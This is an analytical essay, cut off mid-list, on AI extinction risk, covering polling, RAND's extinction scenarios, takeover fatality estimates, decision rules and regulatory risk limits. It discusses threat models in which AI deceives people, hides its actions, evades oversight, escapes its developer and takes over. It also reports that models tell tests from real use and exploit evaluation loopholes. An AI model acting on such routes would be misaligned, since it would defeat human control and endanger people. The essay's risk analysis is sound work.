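CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% put safety ahead of staying in the lead. These results are compatible because people can want both safety and the lead, and only Reuters/Ipsos asked them to choose. A treaty that slowed the United States and China equally would avoid that choice, so it might have more support than the United States slowing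 down alone.

Opinion outside the United States is similar. In the six countries that Public First polled, support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% preferred to continue. Digi24 reports that majorities in several countries would accept falling behind others for a safer approach. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause.

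AI researchers were more divided over how fast AI should progress. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster. Most of the same group had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Some may have thought that slower progress would not reduce the danger, or that the benefits of faster progress outweighed it.

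### A growing political divide

Preventing extinction is an appealing policy goal partly because people with opposing politics can agree on it. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both headlined a September event calling for stronger control of AI. Among voters, though, concern is becoming more partisan.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found a similar change in general attitudes. From 2023 to June 2026, the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% to 63%, while the share of conservative Republicans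 fell by 14 percentage points. The views of moderates in both parties hardly changed.

The size of the partisan divide depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A CBS News poll from the same week found that views did not closely follow party. In the Politico poll, which grouped people as left or right by their 2024 vote, 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding the "significant" and "moderate" answers brings the totals to 72% on the left and 61% on the right, so majorities of both groups considered the danger real.

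The left and right disagreed more about what to do. People on the left preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, but people on the right did so by only 44% to 40%. Trump has rejected Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligent AI because he wants the United States to lead the race. Independent safety standards have much broader support. Only 14% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll did not support them, too few to make up a majority of either party.

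## Could AI kill every human?

Trying to prevent AI from killing everyone would waste effort if AI could never do it. In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the research organization RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which they examined whether AI could kill everyone but not whether it would try.

### The RAND study

Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to refute it by working out how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. A collapse of civilization did not count, because some people would survive it. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one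 in three attempts would not prove it, and neither result would show how probable extinction is.

RAND found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh also considers nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone directly. He cites a model in which a war between the United States and Russia kills more than five billion people, mainly through famine. That would leave about three billion people alive, and another team of scientists predicts milder effects.

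The RAND team could not rule out extinction from pathogens. They thought engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone exposed. But isolated communities would cut off outside contact, and AI would have to find and kill them too. By then so many workers would have died that the power supply and data centers AI depends on would almost certainly have shut down.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move toward the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases, released deliberately on an industrial scale, could make the whole planet too hot for humans. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but wrote that it was unclear what AI would contribute. The scenario that most clearly ends in extinction is therefore weak evidence that AI in particular could cause it.

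These dangers could also combine. A small population that survived one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, so humanity might die out long after the original attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh takes such combinations seriously but calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several known threats together.

### The last 800,000 people

A catastrophe can kill almost everyone and still fall far short of extinction. The table assumes a world population of eight billion.

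| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave well over 100 times that many. To get from the third row of the table to the fourth, an attacker would have to kill another 792,000 people, who would probably be among the hardest to reach. The first row has a partial historical precedent. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but Indigenous peoples survived.

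Humanity's survival would depend on where the survivors lived and whether they could reach each other, as well as on how many there were. If 8,000 people lived in scattered groups of 20 that never met, they might die out, while the same number living together on a fertile island might recover. The arithmetic shows that extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe that kills billions, but it doesn't rule extinction out.

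### Four conditions for extinction

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

1. It has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep its actions hidden for long enough.
4. It can continue to operate without humans to maintain it.

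Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI system that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally, although he opposes shutting down AI development.

The fourth condition fits the pathogen scenario better than the climate one. After a pandemic, AI would have to keep working to find the survivors. In the climate scenario, the greenhouse gases would stay in the atmosphere for centuries even if every computer stopped. The Sociable's summary of the minimum abilities AI would need in that scenario does not include surviving without people. A system that destroyed itself along with humanity might therefore need to meet only the first three conditions.

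### Means nobody has thought of

The RAND team could only study methods they knew about. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that chimpanzees probably could not list all the ways humans could wipe them out, and that people are in a similar position with superintelligent AI. He mentions pathogens and nuclear war, which RAND examined, but also expects that future AI could kill in ways people do not understand. He stresses that current systems do not raise this fear.

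New dangers do appear. In 2024, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, leading biologists called for a halt to research toward "mirror bacteria", a synthetic form of life not found in nature, which they feared could cause harm of unprecedented scope. He thinks technologies that nobody has developed yet may be the greatest direct threat of human extinction. If he is right, a study of three familiar dangers could miss the most important one.

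*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AI would quickly find new means of killing people. It says such an AI would be at least as capable as a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans and so do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up as much, just as a car that was 100 times as fast would not make grocery shopping 100 times as fast. It expects a superintelligent system to get around this by planning carefully, running simulations and working with very small machines or microorganisms, which allow faster experiments.

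Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that intelligence is not the same as power. His essay reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in which a fictional AI system escapes its developer, starts a pandemic and eventually invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus points out that people could make many of these steps harder, for instance by securing laboratories or using other AI systems to watch for signs of malice. Inventing the factories might be difficult even for a system somewhat smarter than any human. The system might also face billions of other capable AI agents, some of which could be on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents loyal.

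Russell is right that a list of known methods cannot show that humanity is safe. But his argument doesn't support any particular probability of extinction, because people can't judge how hard unknown methods would be. The RAND study is good evidence that the known methods would be difficult, but it provides little evidence about what an AI could do if it invented new ones.

### Extinction as a side effect

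The RAND team found extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless somebody intended it. MIRI disputes that this holds for superintelligent AI. It thinks an AI system with the wrong goals would be as indifferent to people as a builder is to the crabgrass on a building site. MIRI's Nate Soares told Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect". Land, energy and materials are useful for almost any goal, and people need them to live. If the system built machines that copied themselves, their numbers could grow exponentially, and MIRI thinks their heat and waste could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

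This resembles Critch and Krueger's argument that large changes to the Earth would eventually remove something people need. It also challenges RAND's first condition, since AI would need only a goal that conflicted with human survival.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different amounts of human control. Vermeer and colleagues thought nobody could overheat the planet by accident, because people would stop production on that scale unless it was hidden from them. MIRI describes a system that people can no longer stop. Extinction therefore has to be deliberate only while people can still intervene. After that, an indifferent AI could be enough, but it would already need to control a vast industry that ran without human workers. MIRI drops the first condition by assuming that AI has met the second and fourth.

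### Who might survive a takeover

AI would not have to kill most people to take power. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory uses the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 as an example. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. An AI system that gained control in this way could later cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

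The example shows that conquest can be much easier than extermination, but conquerors usually leave most of the conquered alive. The chimpanzee comparison has the same weakness, since humans could wipe out chimpanzees but have not, partly because some people want them to survive.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who expects that a takeover would probably kill a large share of humanity, still doubts that it would kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AI seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. He reaches this figure by adding three dangers:

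- Industrial growth makes the Earth unlivable (about 15%).
- AI systems actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition (about 4%).
- The takeover itself kills everyone (about 5%).

In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. On these figures, the expected death toll from a takeover is about half of humanity.

Greenblatt thinks people might survive because keeping them alive would take little time and few resources. He estimates that doing so would probably delay an AI civilization's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival could be reason enough. He puts the chance that AI would have such a preference at about 85%, and the chance that the preference would then be enough to prevent mass death from industrial growth at about 80%, which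 gives roughly 70% for both.

Paul Christiano makes a similar argument in a reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting nature or respecting gods they do not believe in. Christiano still puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. He worries most about wars between AI systems, in which a few days' delay could mean defeat. He also fears that a relatively weak system might have to kill people to secure its position, while a very powerful one could safely leave them alone.

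Soares replies that making AI care about humans even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An AI that did care about something like humans might replace them with creatures it liked better. He also thinks AI would have a reason to kill people who might build a rival superintelligence, though Christiano believes a powerful system could guard against this using very few resources. They disagree mainly about what training produces. Christiano expects a messy collection of preferences, at least a few of which might favor humans. Nobody has trained a superintelligent system, so neither can test his view.

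Greenblatt's 25% also depends on his definition of death. He does not count people as dead if they agree to have their minds copied into computers and live on in that form. Anyone who defines extinction as the death of every biological human might give a higher figure.

Greenblatt does not think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do about AI. But the numbers do affect which outcomes policy should aim to prevent. By his estimate, three out of four takeovers would leave survivors, so those takeovers would not count as failures of a policy meant only to prevent extinction. Humans would still have lost control of their future, and billions might be dead. Anyone who accepts his reasoning has a strong argument for a policy that also aims to prevent permanent disempowerment.

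### How sudden it would have to be

None of RAND's three scenarios kills everyone in a few days. A pandemic could spread quickly, but hunting down isolated survivors would take longer, and so would overheating the planet. Even the fast version of MIRI's scenario takes months. The Existential Risk Observatory's argument has no time limit.

Other routes to extinction, such as gradual disempowerment, would be slow from the start. According to The Debrief, the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a single decisive catastrophe from "accumulative" risks, which gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less likely than the decisive one, but says the idea needs more evidence.

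An extinction caused by AI could be slow. A hidden project could take years to prepare, and a population that had lost control could take generations to die out. Speed matters to the separate argument that people would have no time to adapt, but even in that case the deaths could be slow if people lost the ability to intervene before they understood the danger.

A target limited to everyone dying within days or weeks therefore covers the version of extinction with the least support, which depends almost entirely on methods nobody has yet described. A target that covered any involuntary extinction, whether sudden or slow, would keep most of the moral agreement and include the routes that researchers can study.

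### The four conditions in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that to do so, AI would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities mostly concern RAND's second and third conditions, and most of the new evidence is about them.

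On the third condition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that some exploit loopholes in evaluations. Both behaviors would help a system hide what it can do. But misleading an evaluator is much easier than recruiting people for a large physical project and concealing that project from governments.

AI agents have also broken into computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. This is only partly relevant to the second condition, because access to a company's servers does not give an AI system control of a laboratory or a chemical plant.

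There is much less evidence that AI has the objective of killing everyone. According to Axios, experts generally agree that today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world. But people could give an AI that objective. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve agent attacks, wanted to kill all of humanity except its own few thousand members. Russell thinks human misuse is a greater danger in the next year or two than AI acting on its own.

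The fourth condition is the furthest from being tested. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the milestone as a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In January, Cotra considered this plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she debated the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, who argued that AI might never reach this milestone. They disagreed partly about the limits of humanoid robots and about practical knowledge that workers have but nobody has written down. AI could become very good at science and still depend on people who know how to repair a power station or run a chip factory. As long as it depended on them, it would have a practical reason to keep many of them alive.

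## Decision rules that turn a worst case into a priority

People who agree that AI might kill everyone, and that this would be terrible, can still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. They need a decision rule, a way of choosing among policies when nobody knows how each will turn out. Different rules can lead to opposite policies from the same facts.

Suppose a government has to choose one AI policy for the next 50 years. It can let companies continue at full speed, make them slow down, or ban advanced AI. The table gives invented probabilities and values for four outcomes, where a value of 0 represents a peaceful world without advanced AI.

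| Policy | Extinction (−1,000) | Lesser disaster (−100) | Lost benefits (0) | Full benefits (+100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10% | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Slow down | 2% | 5% | 30% | 63% |
| Ban | 0% | 5% | 95% | 0% |

The lesser disaster kills a tenth of humanity, so it is a tenth as bad as extinction if only deaths count. It could happen even under a ban, for example through a war over enforcement. In a second version of the example, extinction is 100 times less likely, with a chance of 0.1% if companies continue and 0.02% if they slow down. The chance of the full benefits rises by as much as the chance of extinction falls, and nothing else changes.

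### Expected value

A policy's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability:

EV = Σ P(outcome) × V(outcome)

If companies continue, this gives 0.10 × (−1,000) + 0.10 × (−100) + 0.80 × 100 = −30. Slowing down scores 38 and the ban scores −5, so the government should slow AI down. In the second version, continuing scores about 79, slowing down about 60 and the ban still −5, so the government should let companies continue.

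If slowing down always removes four-fifths of the extinction risk, it becomes a better choice than continuing once the chance of extinction from continuing reaches about 2.3%. The ban gives up so many benefits that it would beat slowing down only if that chance were above about 30%.

The answer also depends on how bad extinction is. The value of −1,000 counts only the people who die. Someone who also counts future generations might use −1,000,000, and the ban would then have the highest expected value even in the second version.

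The best-known objection to expected value is that a tiny chance of a vast loss can outweigh everything else. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. On that figure, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives, so a government maximizing expected value should prefer it to a program certain to save 9 million people alive today. Cremer and Kemp complain that people who reason this way have no principled guidance about when to put living people first.

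One reply is to ignore far-fetched dangers. Hopster writes that scholars of precaution disagree about a great deal but seem to agree that only realistic threats warrant precaution. Applying this rule still requires deciding which threats are realistic, and people disagree about whether extinction from AI is one of them.

The case for slowing AI down also doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities. Even a 0.1% chance of extinction is a million times as high as one in a billion, and many researchers give higher estimates. At 10%, expected value favored slowing down even without counting future people. The objection works best against someone who thinks extinction from AI is almost impossible but would accept any sacrifice to prevent it.

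### Maximin

The maximin rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of continuing or slowing down is extinction, at −1,000, and the worst outcome of the ban is the lesser disaster, at −100. The ban is therefore the maximin choice whether the chance of extinction is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion.

Maximin would favor the ban even if AI were almost certain to cure every disease. It also fails when every option could end in the same catastrophe. If a secret project gave the ban a one-in-a-million chance of ending in extinction, all three policies would have the same worst outcome, and maximin would rank them equally. Bostrom similarly argued in 2013 that, because people can never eliminate all existential risk, maximin would have them assume that extinction is coming and enjoy the time they have left.

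In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off. But he thinks it can be attractive in special conditions.

### When maximin makes sense

The most important of these conditions is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a choice devised by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either earn you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either earn you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might choose A. If you had no idea of the chance, B would look much more sensible.

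Gardiner argued in 2006 that people should avoid the worst case if three conditions, which he took from John Rawls's work on justice, all hold:

1. They have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes they can hardly accept.

He added that the threat must be realistic. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met these conditions. Sunstein thinks that the crop example is badly out of date, and that a similar argument Jon Elster made about nuclear power in 1983 is too. Elster had dismissed solar, wind and water power as little more than "interesting side options". People who think they would lose little by avoiding a technology can misjudge both the technology and its alternatives.

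One objection to Gardiner's principle is that it is trivial. People would pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe without the principle, and disputed policies usually cost far more. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so AI fails Gardiner's second condition.

Economists have also objected that only someone with an unlimited fear of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people know the probabilities, or at least act as if they did. He accepts that the objection has some force when people can narrow the probability to a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

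Sunstein's own test is less strict than Gardiner's. He asks how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. In one of his examples, the outcomes of one option range from −5 to 10, and those of another from −6 to 15. People can reasonably choose the second option for its larger possible gain if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, but they have a much better reason to choose the first if that difference is a matter of life and death.

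In the three-policy example, the ban's worst outcome is 900 units better than the worst outcome of slowing down, but the ban gives up any chance of a benefit worth 100 units. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst cases are very different, the possible gains are similar, and caution does not mean giving up too much. The ban meets only the first condition clearly. He says hard cases like this require judgment because no simple rule will do. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable, including against AI, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. Slowing AI down could be one such measure.

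He also warns against applying maximin to one danger after another. Suppose a society faces 20 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and 20 extremely bad ones, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. If it spends all it can afford on the first potential catastrophe, it will have nothing left for the disasters that are almost certain. A government that used maximin against AI would also have to explain why it did not do the same for engineered pathogens or nuclear war.

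*There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether a single principle can capture what people mean by caution. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. On this view, a government could be cautious about AI in many ways without adopting any version of maximin.

### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe:

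P(OK) = 1 − P(existential catastrophe)

In the first version of the example, this probability is 90% if companies continue, 98% if they slow down and 100% under the ban. In the second version, it is 99.9%, 99.98% and 100%. Maxipok therefore favors the ban in both versions. Unlike maximin, it can still rank the options if the ban is imperfect. For example, if secret projects gave the ban a 3% chance of ending in extinction, maxipok would favor slowing down in both versions.

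However, maxipok treats all OK outcomes as equal. In the second version, the ban gives up a 65% chance of the full benefits to remove a 0.02% chance of extinction. A disaster that kills 800 million people also counts as "OK" if humanity recovers. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral goals. It works best if nearly all the value at stake depends on avoiding existential catastrophe, a claim that *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes.

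Maxipok also depends on how people define an existential catastrophe. If the 50-year ban in the example were permanent, Bostrom's definition could count it as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach its technological potential. Maxipok would then favor slowing down, but someone who wanted to prevent only extinction would still choose the ban.

### A fixed limit on the probability

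A government could instead decide in advance how much risk of extinction is acceptable, reject every policy that exceeds this limit, and choose the remaining policy with the highest expected value. With a limit of 1%, only the ban is acceptable in the first version of the example. In the second version, all three policies are acceptable, so the government lets companies continue.

The choice of limit can matter as much as the estimate of the risk. In the first version, Scott Aaronson's personal limit of 2% would barely allow slowing down, while a 1% limit would rule it out. A limit of one in a million would rule out every option except the ban in both versions.

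| Rule | 10% chance of extinction if AI continues | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Slow down | Continue |
| Maximin | Ban | Ban |
| Gardiner's conditions for maximin | Not met | Not met |
| Sunstein's test for maximin | Not clearly met | Not clearly met |
| Maxipok, with a temporary ban | Ban | Ban |
| Limit of 1%, then expected value | Ban | Continue |

People who follow maximin or maxipok would choose the ban at either probability, so better forecasts would not help them choose among these three policies. But forecasts matter a great deal to people who use expected value or a fixed limit.

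### Probabilities without a track record

Forecasters have no past cases of AI causing human extinction from which to calculate its probability. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using extinction estimates in policy for much the same reason.

One way around the problem is to treat every possibility as equally likely, which Sunstein calls arbitrary. The result also depends on how people list the possibilities. Extinction gets 50% if the list is "extinction" and "survival", but 25% if the list is the four outcomes in the example.

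The economist Milton Friedman thought the problem was not real, because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to everything and infer those probabilities from their choices. On this view, someone who accepts the other numbers in the example and prefers continuing to slowing down is acting as if the chance of extinction were below 2.3%. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty.

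He is right that a choice does not create knowledge, but the implied number is still a useful check. A legislator who wants AI companies to continue at full speed can ask whether she believes the risk is that low, and one who wants a ban can ask whether he believes it is above 30%.

Governments can sometimes rule out a policy when they know only a range for the probability of extinction. Suppose experts agree only that the chance of extinction from continuing is between 0.1% and 10%. Slowing down has a higher expected value than the ban throughout that range, so the government can reject the ban without settling on a number. It cannot choose between continuing and slowing down, because slowing down is better only if the chance is above 2.3%. Research could settle that choice by narrowing the range to 3–10%, but not by narrowing it to 1–5%.

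*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to focus on bad outcomes, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. People who are averse to ambiguity assume unfavorable probabilities when they cannot find precise ones, so better evidence should make them less pessimistic. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. For example, someone who gave extinction more than about 25 times its ordinary weight would slow AI down even if the chance of extinction were known to be 0.1%.

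### Vermeer's argument against a shutdown

RAND's Michael Vermeer argues in Scientific American that possible extinction does not justify stopping AI. He thinks a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits. Since they do care, he thinks they should not give up those benefits to avoid a possible but highly uncertain catastrophe.

Vermeer's point is close to Gardiner's second condition, and he is right that AI does not meet it. But this defeats only one argument for a shutdown. Someone can care a great deal about the benefits and still think the risk is too high. If the government in the example could choose only between continuing and a ban, the ban would have the higher expected value once the chance of extinction passed about 7.7%, even with the benefits fully counted. To reject a shutdown on these grounds, Vermeer would need to show that the chance of extinction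 is low enough, and the RAND study did not estimate it.

People who would stop AI can answer that he counts benefits that might never arrive, because if MIRI is right about superintelligent AI, nobody would be alive to enjoy its cures. They can also argue that stopping the most dangerous AI would not require giving up most of the benefits. Miotti's proposed ban would still allow less powerful models, and Critch and Krueger expect large benefits from AI that people can still stop.

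In the example, this argument raises the value of "lost benefits", because people would still have less powerful AI. If that outcome were worth 70 instead of 0, the ban would beat slowing down in the first version, by about 62 to 59, and slowing down would beat continuing in the second, by about 81 to 79. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many of AI's benefits require the systems most likely to escape human control. A ban would still cause harm, including the deaths of people whom more advanced AI could have cured.

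Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that could overheat the planet, watching for pandemics more closely, and investing in AI safety research. These measures would lower the risk of extinction from several causes without giving up much of what AI offers, so they come much closer than a shutdown to meeting Gardiner's second condition. They would do less against a superintelligent system that found a method nobody had prepared for.

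### The UK's reasonable worst cases

Governments already have to decide which extreme disasters to plan for. The UK's National Risk Register lists the most serious dangers facing the country, 95 of them according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding "highly unlikely extremes", and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A new pandemic gets the highest score for impact and a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, so it does not cover a disease that kills nearly everyone.

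Excluding extremes makes sense when a government is deciding how much medicine to store or how many emergency workers to train, because nobody would be left to use a stockpile after human extinction. But a government can still try to prevent an event it could not respond to afterwards, so a list drawn up for emergency planning is a poor guide to prevention.

Officials can also misjudge what is plausible. In a debate in the House of Lords (2023), the opening speaker recalled being told before COVID-19 that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 had died. The UK Government (2026) acknowledges that it had based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza.

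A House of Lords committee examined the system in 2021 and found it deficient, too inflexible, and too centralized and opaque, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. The committee wanted the country to prepare for a wider range of scenarios, including ones it had never experienced. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the inquiry, Sam Hilton had criticized the worst-case scenarios themselves. He explained that the influenza scenario reflected what was challenging yet reasonable to plan for, not just how bad the disease could be. He also argued that a scale that stops at 5 downplays the worst risks, because a severe pandemic already scores 5 for impact and human extinction could not score any higher.

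In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), the UK government said it agreed with the "spirit" of the committee's report. It has since widened its approach to pandemics to include all five routes of transmission, but the 2026 guide still excludes highly unlikely extremes.

The guide treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess chronic risks separately from "acute" ones, which need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. The chronic category suits gradual disempowerment better than a sudden loss of control, which would be acute by the guide's definition. The guide does cover how AI could worsen acute risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier.

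In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, said in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the science department's separate AI risk register includes them, but did not promise that the next register would. The government has also set out five scenarios for AI in 2030 that departments can test their policies against, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. A department can check whether a policy would hold up in all five without first agreeing on how likely each one is.

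### Accidents a nuclear plant must withstand

Nuclear regulators also choose which disasters to plan for, but they attach an engineering test to each one. A plant's designers must show that it can withstand a list of "design-basis accidents" without endangering the public. In one standard case, the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor suddenly breaks in two. The designers have to show that the emergency cooling system would keep the fuel from overheating, even if such a break is unlikely.

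An accident outside the list can still happen. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had planned for a tsunami of about 6 meters, but in 2011 a wave of about 14 meters flooded the plant's backup generators, and three reactors melted down. American regulators later required plants to prepare for events beyond those they were designed to withstand, for instance by keeping portable pumps and generators on hand.

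An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to assume that its model will try to escape and to show that its safeguards would hold. Nobody would have to agree on how likely the model is to try. But engineers can calculate how hot nuclear fuel will get much more reliably than developers can predict what a highly capable AI system will do.

### Numerical limits for AI

Some industries limit the probability of disaster directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give several examples:

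| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Various industries and countries | Accident that kills 1,000 people | Acceptable below limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year |

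By these standards, even the second version of the three-policy example is extremely dangerous. A 0.1% chance over 50 years averages about 1 in 50,000 a year. That is 20 times the most permissive limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and extinction would kill eight million times as many. If the limit tightened in proportion to deaths, the acceptable chance of extinction would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year. No existing method could show that an AI system met such a limit. Aviation and nuclear regulators have decades of records of equipment failures, but AI regulators have nothing comparable for extinction.

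Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, so a company just under the upper limit still has a reason to improve its safeguards. Critics call the standard vague and say it can discourage innovation.

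Koessler and her colleagues recommend that an AI company or regulator first choose an acceptable level of risk, then trace the ways a model could cause harm to identify which abilities would push the risk over that limit. Companies can test for these abilities far more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a disaster, so Koessler and her colleagues do not want them to rely on risk estimates alone. Until those estimates improve, the limit would be only one consideration among several.

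A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask different experts about different steps, so that no single expert can easily steer the final number. For a biological attack, one expert might estimate how much a model helps someone obtain a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it.

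Regulators would also have to decide whether a limit applies to each company or to all companies together. If each of ten companies ran an independent 1% risk of causing extinction, the combined risk would be almost 10%. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related problem when companies measure only the risk they add. If each company assumes that its competitors will behave recklessly, its own recklessness may seem to add little risk.

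At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define when severe risks would be intolerable, but they could base that threshold on a model's abilities instead of a probability. California's law and the EU code, which came later, also leave the probability unspecified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists assessing the risk of losing control of AI as a research topic.

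Officials therefore still describe the danger mostly in words. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told lawmakers that the UK's AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. To apply a numerical limit, someone would have to turn that judgment into a probability and defend it to the companies the limit would restrict.

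## From an outcome to avoid to governance goals

Regulators usually improve their rules after something goes wrong. When a plane crashes, investigators look for the cause and recommend changes for other planes. Nobody could do this after human extinction, so a government that wants to prevent it has to get the rules right without having seen it happen. It must work backward from extinction to something people can observe and limit beforehand.

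### Six steps from outcome to rule

1. Name the outcome to prevent.
2. Write threat models that describe how AI could cause it.
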